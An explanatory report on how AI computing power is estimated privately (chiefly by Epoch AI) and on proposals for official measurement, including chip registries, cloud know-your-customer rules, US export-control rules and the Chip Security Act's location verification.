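# Official measurement of AI computing power: proposals to replace reliance on private estimates

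## How AI compute is estimated today, and what the estimates miss

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Knowing how much compute exists and who has it helps show which companies can develop the most capable models and whether US limits on chip exports to China work. Most public figures are private estimates, which analysts, researchers or journalists infer without legal power to demand data. Official measurement would use data that a government collects under legal authority or compiles itself. Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to get this data, including chip registries, reporting by cloud companies and location checks on exported chips.

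The most complete public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes datasets on chip sales, owners, users and imports. Official bodies also rely on its work. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to chart AI computing clusters and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Because chips differ widely in power, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, so a TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. This measure relies on specifications on paper and leaves out memory and the speed of links between chips. Leaving these out can make a large difference. By a broader index in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

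### Sold, owned, used, located

Suppose Nvidia sells a GPU to Oracle, which installs it in Abilene, Texas, and rents it to OpenAI. The chip is an Nvidia sale, Oracle's property, part of OpenAI's capacity, and part of the compute located in the United States. If the data centre were in Malaysia and the tenant were Chinese, a Chinese company would be using a chip that it did not own and that had never entered China. Epoch AI points out that US export controls allowed such rentals as of early 2026.

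Chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than half of them in that year. This figure replaces the total of over 15 million that The Decoder reported in January 2026 in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Perhaps 16 million were running, if chips take about three months to go from sale to operation. Epoch AI puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at under 4 million. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024.

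Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. This 72% is close to the earlier 71% only by coincidence, since it covers all chips located in the United States, while the 71% covers five American companies' compute worldwide. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, gives the US share for the first half of 2026 as 78%, and China's share as 18% when counting chips rather than processing power.

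These totals go out of date quickly. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued through 2026, sales that year would exceed all previous sales combined.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. It starts with the revenue that Nvidia reports for data-centre computing, $111 billion for the nine months to October 2025, and subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services. It then uses remarks on earnings calls to divide the rest roughly between chip models, and divides each model's revenue by a price pieced together from press reports and analysts. It puts the price of an H100 in 2024 at $25,000 to $32,000 and that of the newer GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000, though it calls the second range a "somewhat unprincipled widening" of a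 narrower one. A simulation draws every uncertain input thousands of times, and Epoch AI publishes the middle 90% of results as its interval. Epoch AI notes that most intervals span about a factor of two.

Estimating Google's TPU volumes takes an extra step because Google buys the chips through the chip designer Broadcom, and neither company publishes volumes. Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026 shows how the uncertainty accumulates. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts its AI chip revenue at $16.7 billion. The other inputs below come from Epoch AI's documentation, with the simplifying assumption that every TPU was a v7.

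| Step | Low count | Middle | High count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI chip revenue | $16.7bn | $16.7bn | $16.7bn |
| Share from custom processors | 65% | 67.5% | 70% |
| Google's share of that | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| Price per chip | $14,700 | $12,000 | $9,800 |
| Chips | 576,000 | 789,000 | 1,070,000 |

Epoch AI's own estimate for the quarter is roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. The close match is partly luck, since most of these inputs describe 2024 and 2025. The table's range also assumes that every input is at its extreme in the same direction, so a simulated 90% interval would be somewhat narrower. For comparison, Epoch AI's published estimate for Nvidia's A100 in the third quarter of 2022 has a median of 215,200 chips and a 90% interval of 165,507 to 279,450.

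Most of the uncertainty comes from price, which alone accounts for a factor of 1.5. Product mix, which the table ignores, can matter nearly as much. If a tenth of Google's spending went to the older v6e at about $4,100 per chip, the count would rise by about 150,000 chips. Broadcom also planned to start selling TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic in 2026, so Google's share of the revenue is no longer enough to determine how many TPUs exist.

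Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare test of these estimates when he announced that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. The estimates from Epoch AI's model were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its total chip count was about 2% too low. Because a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the processing power of an H100, a Hopper chip, the estimate of total processing power was about 7% too low.

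Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was less accurate: it first put the number of chips at 2.5 million, mostly from the size of two data-centre campuses, and Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. Most of the difference in accuracy is probably because the Nvidia estimate started from audited revenue, which the Trainium2 estimate did not use. Epoch AI also leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips and those made by Intel and several start-ups, which it judges to be under 10% of the world's stock.

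### From chips to owners and users

To assign Nvidia's chips to owners, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half by company using estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, and checks the results against capital spending. Epoch AI raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13% because, at 11%, the portion of Meta's investment going to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom. For 2025, it estimates Microsoft's share at 21% and Amazon's and Google's at about 9% each. The method depends on the research that analysts choose to make public, and Epoch AI warns against treating its figures as a substitute for the research they sell.

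CoreWeave's computing power is easier to estimate than most companies' because it has disclosed its chip count. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. In a mandatory 2025 filing with the US securities regulator, it reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Using that count and later power figures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 852,000 H100-equivalents a year later, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000. The top of that interval is about 7% above the bottom, whereas a factor of two is normal. The interval may be too narrow, since it rests on assumptions about which chips CoreWeave bought in 2025, but the disclosure removed most of the guesswork about price and market share.

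OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so estimating what they use requires different evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from electricity use. OpenAI said it had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix and divides by the power each type draws, which gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Part of the uncertainty comes from a one-in-ten chance that the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other overheads. Part comes from the delay between a chip's sale and its use, anywhere from half a quarter to two quarters, which affects how many of the chips were the newer, more efficient kind. The power that servers need beyond the chips themselves is also uncertain. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion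 gives 1.64 million, which supports the first estimate.

Anthropic's figure is less well supported because it comes from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, while reported cloud spending suggests 42%. Cheaper chips and late growth could explain the difference, but Epoch AI leaves the question open.

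Owners that Epoch AI does not track by name hold about a quarter of Nvidia's compute. Neoclouds probably hold most of it, alongside projects that foreign governments have championed. No public breakdown of this group exists. Most smuggled chips appear to pass through it.

### Smuggled chips

A smuggled chip usually begins as an ordinary sale. Nvidia books the revenue when a server maker or an Asian cloud company takes delivery, so estimates of the world total count the chip correctly. But they then have the wrong owner and location for it, and the people who know the right ones have strong reasons not to disclose them.

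*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first widely cited estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China. It multiplied the likely number of Chinese resellers by the likely volume of each, which gave a central estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024. CNAS's announcement, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China...* (2025), gives the range as 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a cross-check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

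Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much AI compute has been smuggled into China. On the export side, it adds up chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that total: servers that employees of the manufacturer Supermicro allegedly routed to China, and some 50,000 GPUs that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported but Nvidia could not find in its data centres. After discounting for false allegations and scaling up for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI reaches a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it applies the CNAS method to newer press reports and gets 700,000. Combining the two gives an estimate of 660,000 through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

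Epoch AI also compares these results with a projection by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01m) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3m) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09m) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59m) |

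The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and half of Epoch AI's model is derived from it. The most important number, the share of smuggling that is detected, is close to a guess. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Averaging the two approaches also narrows the interval mathematically without adding any new evidence.

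Estimates of China's total compute depend considerably on how many chips are smuggled in. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025, about 6% of the world's stock. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips raises the share to about 9%. At the top of the smuggling range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

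### What governments can already see

Governments hold much relevant information, and private estimates draw on some of it. Company accounts are the most reliable part, but they are in dollars rather than units of computing power. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost just under $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, or close to $40 billion a year. At the rental prices Epoch AI assumes for 2024, $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, that could rent between 1.8 and 3 million H100-equivalents for a year.

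Export licence files come closer to identifying chips and buyers. But a licence only shows that a sale was allowed, and the chips may not have shipped. Nvidia had US approval to sell its H200 to China, yet shipments had not begun by the end of January 2026. Sales inside the United States, where most of the compute is, don't need an export licence.

Epoch AI's estimates by country depend on customs records, which help because nearly all advanced AI chips cross the border into Taiwan for packaging. But the product codes in these records are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas, a trade-data site. Two governments may also record the same trade differently. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with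 $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025), which suggests that US agencies could not track the chips on their own.

Investigators know more than they publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had stopped Supermicro shipments to the suspect buyer long before the indictment made the case public. But case files cover only suspects, and open records show very little. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in six months of Chinese university purchasing records.

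Official and private figures are hard to combine because they may count different things. The Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend AI chips at 200,000, while Epoch AI's synthesis of analysts' estimates put it at about 800,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, in which case both numbers could be right. ChinaTalk, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, hopes that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of its own. US policy already relies on some estimate of this kind, because the rules for licensing H200 exports require applicants to show that sales to China will not reduce the supply for US customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* offers its private model as a way to check this.

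## Proposals for chip registries and cloud reporting

Nvidia has records of how many chips it has sold, and cloud companies have records of who rents their chips. Supporters of official measurement want governments to require companies to share some of these records. A chip registry would list individual AI chips with their owners and usually their locations. Cloud reporting would cover customers who rent large amounts of compute.

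### The case for counting compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the supporters' case at length. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), several universities and other research groups. The paper begins by contrasting chips, which are physical objects that come from very few firms, with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily copy and share.

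The argument depends on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because large-scale AI work often needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because an owner or government can keep someone from using a chip. It is quantifiable, because companies can measure and report it. Its supply chain is also concentrated. A handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits, so a regulator could learn a lot from them.

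Sastry and colleagues use "visibility" to mean a government's ability to track how companies develop and use advanced AI. They list four ways to gain it: estimating companies' capabilities from public information, requiring cloud companies and developers to report training compute, setting up an international chip registry, and monitoring workloads with techniques that protect privacy. Epoch AI already does a version of the first. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these are desirable.

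A company can measure its own computing power much more easily than outsiders can. Amazon could count its Trainium2 chips, while Epoch AI's first outside estimate was almost 80% too high. This supports requiring companies to report their chip counts, but even a correct count doesn't show how the chips are being used.

The proposals also differ in what the data would be used for. Enforcing export controls requires identifying particular chips and customers, including customers' parent companies, and the government can keep that information secret. Early warning of a powerful new model requires prompt reports of who is using large amounts of compute for training, but not serial numbers. Public statistics require complete totals in a consistent unit, but they could be published months late and without naming any customer. A system designed for one purpose can easily fail at another, and export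 licence files, for example, would help an investigator more than a statistician.

### How a chip registry would work

The most demanding use for a registry is verifying an international agreement to limit AI training. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how countries could do this. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep enough information to prove to inspectors which training run had produced it. The scheme would fail if a developer had a large stock of chips that the inspectors didn't know about, so Shavit also proposes monitoring the chip supply chain.

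A registry entry would begin at manufacture, when the factory or chip designer would record each chip's unique identifier, model and first buyer. The identifier would have to be hard to remove or copy. This stage is the easiest to cover because so few companies make advanced chips. It also supplies the total that all later records must match.

The seller and the buyer would both report each sale, so if one failed to report it, the other's report would reveal the omission. Companies such as Supermicro install several GPUs in one server and sell the server, so the registry would also need to link each chip to its server. A registry that recorded only owners, not users, would miss rentals. It would show that Oracle owned the chips in Abilene, but not that OpenAI used them.

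Owners would also have to report when they scrapped a chip, ideally with confirmation from a recycler or the manufacturer. Otherwise a smuggler could claim that missing chips had broken.

The registry's operator could then look for gaps by comparing the number of chips made with the number in service, in storage and destroyed. This would reveal undeclared chips, but not chips that an owner falsely claimed to have. Detecting false claims requires inspections, though not of every chip. If an owner has registered 50,000 chips and secretly sold 500 of them, or 1%, the chance that a random check of *n* chips finds at least one missing is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 300 checks. If only 50 chips were missing, a 95% chance would require about 3,000 checks.

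This calculation assumes that the inspector chooses which chips to check and that the owner can't copy identifiers or borrow chips for the inspection. Remote location checks might make inspections cheaper, and Congress may authorise a record of exported chips to go with them. For a company like Megaspeed, even a simple comparison of import records with the machines in its data centres would have raised suspicion.

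A registry that began with new production would also miss all chips already sold unless their owners declared them. If sales kept growing at their recent rate, newly registered chips would soon outnumber the older ones. The registry might then be adequate for statistics, but an agreement to limit training would still have to cover the millions of older chips.

Later proposals for such an agreement set very low thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents be monitored. At that threshold, small companies and university laboratories would have to take part.

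Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could leak commercial and strategic secrets, concentrate power and encourage companies to evade the rules. A registry would attract spies because it would show where each country's and company's chips were. Sastry and colleagues propose excluding small-scale compute, among other safeguards. This would protect individuals and small firms but hinder export enforcement, because the resellers in CNAS's smuggling estimate could avoid the registry by making small purchases. One compromise would be to record every data-centre chip sale but inspect only large owners.

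### What a cloud company can see

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme that focuses on the people who use the chips. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who their clients are. When the paper was written, US cloud companies had no such duty before renting out advanced AI compute. Microsoft had already proposed a similar scheme.

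Under the scheme, the government would set a compute threshold and revise it as training methods improved. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers above it, look for fraud and keep records. They would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile to the Commerce Department, which could order them to refuse service. The scheme would help with early warning and enforcement, but it would not produce a national total because most records would stay with the cloud companies. To produce one, the government would also have to collect figures on ordinary customers.

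Egan and Heim would define the threshold as a total number of operations, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. The US government chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that peak, each chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the threshold corresponds to about 70 million chip-hours. A customer would need to run 10,000 H100s for more than nine months to reach it.

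The 40% is the weak point in this conversion because it depends on how well the customer's software uses the chips. At full efficiency, 28 million chip-hours would be enough. A cloud company could therefore use its bills alone to rule out customers below 28 million hours of 16-bit work, but it would need more information about those between 28 and 70 million.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and others, concludes that information cloud companies largely already have can indicate how much compute a job used and whether it was, for example, large-scale training or inference (running a finished model), without the company reading its customers' code or data. Large-scale training typically puts a steady load on thousands of tightly connected chips, while inference typically involves many small requests that rise and fall with the time of day. A customer who wanted to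 hide a training run could try to blur this difference, so these signals are more useful for classifying honest customers' jobs than for detecting deliberate evasion.

One common objection to cloud reporting is that it invades customers' privacy. Egan and Heim reply that compute providers already hold usage data for each customer, so oversight requires no new intrusion. This is convincing for chip-hours but less so for identity checks, which may require documents about owners that a cloud company would not otherwise collect. It also does not settle what the government may do with the reports.

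To limit costs, they would set the threshold high enough to affect only developers of the most advanced models. At the rental prices Epoch AI assumed for 2024, 70 million H100-hours would cost $105 million to $175 million, and checking the identity of a customer with a bill that size is a trivial expense. Costs would rise quickly if the threshold were lower, or if companies had to check every customer to find the few that mattered.

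Customers might also move to foreign cloud companies. This risk is one reason Egan and Heim oppose a complete ban on Chinese customers. They argue that a ban would reduce American companies' market share and push China to build its own capacity or rent elsewhere. A cloud company can also end a customer's access at any moment, which is impossible with an exported chip, and can see how much each customer uses. To keep KYC rules from driving customers abroad, Egan and Heim rely on America's large share of the cloud market in the short term and on agreements with other governments later. The agreements are the harder part, since a country that declined to join could attract customers by promising them more privacy.

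Gaps would remain even if every cloud company complied. A customer could divide its work between several providers and stay below the threshold at each, so Egan and Heim want providers to share information, with government guidance on how to do so under antitrust law. Companies such as Google and Meta also train models on their own chips, with no outside customer to identify. Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme might extend to in-house compute. A measurement of total computing power would need that extension, because such companies own so much of the total. The scheme also leaves out inference.

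### The 2023 executive order and its draft rules

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 turned parts of these ideas into policy. It required companies to report on training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required owners to report the existence, location and total computing power of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit rate. Of all the US measures, this came closest to official measurement of compute, although it would have missed clusters below the threshold, however many there were.

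The Commerce Department proposed two rules to carry out the order. The first, from January 2024, would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It would not have covered American customers. The second, from September 2024, would have required American developers and cluster owners to file quarterly reports that included their plans for the next six months. It would have applied to in-house compute, closing one of the gaps in know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud companies.

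President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized either draft. The revocation left the draft on developers and clusters without the order it was meant to carry out. The draft on cloud customers was also based on an order about malicious cyber activity that Trump had signed in January 2021, which remained in place.

In its last days the Biden administration had also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. According to the legal news site JD Supra, some shipments above 253 million points of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure used in export controls, could not have left until BIS had received the recipient's promise not to pass the chips on or rent them out remotely. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

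Customer checks later returned in a narrower form. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) requires Chinese buyers of licensed chips to check their own customers, using KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips abroad because BIS held that export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. It gave this opinion in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

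Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a group of countries that includes China and Russia. If a data centre begins serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Owners and operators of data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The bureau will decide each application on its merits.

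"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The law firm Perkins Coie gives a similar ratio, equating 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end GPUs.

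| Measure | Threshold | Approximate equivalent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, training run | 10²⁶ operations | 70 million H100-hours | Revoked |
| 2023 order, cluster | 10²⁰ operations a second | 50,000 H100s | Revoked |
| AI Diffusion Rule, promise sent to BIS | 253 million TPP | 16,000 H100s | Rescinded |
| Remote access rule | 12 million TPP | 760 H100s | In force |

The new threshold is far below the earlier ones because the 2026 rule is meant to deny particular companies a useful amount of compute, whereas the 2023 order was meant to identify the few organisations training the largest models. On the assumptions above, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. To prevent operators from staying under the limit by spreading Chinese customers over several sites, the rule adds together data centres that share resources and balance work as a single system.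 Separate sites with 700 H100s each would apparently still fall below the limit.

The rule will produce some official data, but no general count. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries. This is effectively a know-your-customer duty, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes it as part of complying with the licence requirement, and its summary of the rule includes no general duty to send the results to the government. BIS will learn most about the data centres that apply for licences, and the rule will give it little information about chips in the United States.

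Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers at higher risk of diversion. Shipments are exempt if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States and regular reports are filed. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) says the American companies must file these reports monthly. Morrison Foerster, whose account is more detailed, instead assigns the duty to whoever exports or transfers the chips. The difference matters for measurement because an exporter can report what it shipped, but only the owner can report what is still there. Either way, BIS should get regular data on American companies' chips in countries where private estimates of location are especially weak.

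Another exemption, for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, also depends on reporting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). Malaysia has its own source of data because it has required permits since July 2025 for high-performance American AI chips that leave or pass through the country. EconoTimes also reports that Singapore's government is discussing the rule's scope with Washington and looking for ways to keep legitimate businesses supplied.

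Parts of the rule may still change. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds data centres together. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

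Nvidia has reportedly demanded customer lists from neoclouds. These lists could help Nvidia meet its own duty to investigate where its chips go, and they would fill in part of the market that Epoch AI cannot break down by company. But they would cover only Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in knowing who the neoclouds' customers are. The lists would also remain private unless the government required Nvidia to hand them over.

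## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over tracking exported chips

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would require checks on whether exported AI chips have ended up in countries such as China. Its main purpose is to catch smuggling, but it would also let the Commerce Department keep a registry of American AI chips abroad.

### From location checks to a choice of methods

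Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the original *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require every advanced AI chip to have location verification before export, meaning some way of checking that the chip is where its owner says it is. The bill did not specify a technique.

Later versions allow more time and more methods. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. It is only a proposal, and the final law may differ. It gives Commerce a year and accepts several kinds of "chip security mechanism":

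- Auditors could visit the data centre periodically and count the chips.
- An American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, could periodically attest that it still had all its chips. An American company would also have to show that it kept secure control of their operation, repair and disposal.
- The chip could answer timed signals from a trusted server, a method known as ping-based verification.
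- Commerce could accept any other method that gave it significant confidence that nobody had diverted the chip.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company might only have to sign a statement about its data centre in Frankfurt, while a Malaysian neocloud might face both pings and audits.

The two texts also require different information about a chip. Cotton's bill required checks on its location, whereas Huizenga's amendment requires a reliable way to tell whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". That term covers any country under a US arms embargo and any other that Commerce adds. Such diversion could be ruled out without anyone learning which building the chip was in.

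| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification | Audits, attestations, pings or others |
| Reporting suspected diversion to BIS | Mandatory for licence holders | Commerce may require it |
| Record of chips abroad | Optional | Optional |
| Who must supply data for the record | Holders of export authorisations | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, security or export |
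| Chips inside the United States | Outside its scope | Expressly excluded |
| Waiver | None | Available on conditions |

If Congress enacted the amendment's wording in December 2026, the first requirement could come as late as December 2027. Commerce would then have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them.

### The power to keep a record

Both texts say that the Secretary of Commerce "may" verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, "maintain a record" of such chips, and demand the information needed to keep that record. The record would list "the location and current end-user of each such product". It would be a fairly ambitious chip registry because it would name users as well as owners.

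But the record is optional, so Commerce could meet every deadline in the act and require audits and pings around the world without ever combining the results into a list. Neither text provides for publishing such a list.

If Commerce used the power, the House amendment would give it better data than Cotton's bill, which would let it demand information only from companies with a licence or other authorisation to export. The amendment would also let it ask the chip designer, the server maker, the distributor and the people who guard the data centre, and compare their answers. The power to verify covers chips that a company "has" exported, so it may well extend to chips already abroad.

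Neither version would count chips in the United States. Cotton's bill covers only exports and transfers in foreign countries, and the amendment specifies that it does not direct Commerce to apply its requirements to chips on American soil. The amendment also excludes ordinary processors, network switches and products not designed or marketed for data centres.

### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes passages showing that this version already had the one-year deadline and the choice of methods. In July, Senate negotiators planned to put the bill in the manager's amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. At that point the Trump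 administration had not taken a public position.

Two other bills were part of the same plan. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese government objected to the plan. It also met opposition in Washington, where in November Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to leave chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the AI chip industry.

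The main remaining obstacle was Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which had received Cotton's bill in 2025. On 3 December Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add all three bills and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed.

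As of 4 December the combined text had not been published, though Bloomberg expected it within days, so it is not yet certain which version of the Chip Security Act Congress will vote on. Faisal describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which is closer to the 2026 texts than to Cotton's original. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act would probably become law if it were included in the final text.

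### How a ping limits a chip's location

Ping-based verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A check would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and keeps a matching public key, which can confirm the chip's signature but cannot forge it.
2. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
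3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and uses the public key to check that this particular chip signed the number.
5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond and has to reach the chip and return, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 km between the server and the chip. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

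The random number prevents the chip from computing its response in advance, and the signature prevents another machine from responding in its place. A smuggler could leave a computer in Singapore to receive the server's messages, but that computer would lack the secret key, so it would have to forward them to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the reply.

The 26-millisecond limit is based on the speed of signals in ordinary fibre. Radio links, lasers between satellites and hollow fibre can carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, so a careful verifier would use the stricter limits in the last column.

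| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Fastest reply, ordinary fibre | Fastest reply, full speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 20 km | 0.2 ms | 0.13 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Southern Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Beijing, China | 4,500 km | 45 ms | 30 ms |

Real replies take longer than these minimums because cables don't run straight and routers and software add delay. A reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 10 milliseconds instead of 3. That time would show only that the chip was within 1,000 km of the server, or 1,500 km on the stricter assumption, but either distance rules out Shenzhen.

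A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip could be in China, or in Singapore on a congested network. The test is hard to cheat because a smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it. However, honest owners will sometimes fail the test and have to show by other means that they still have their chips.

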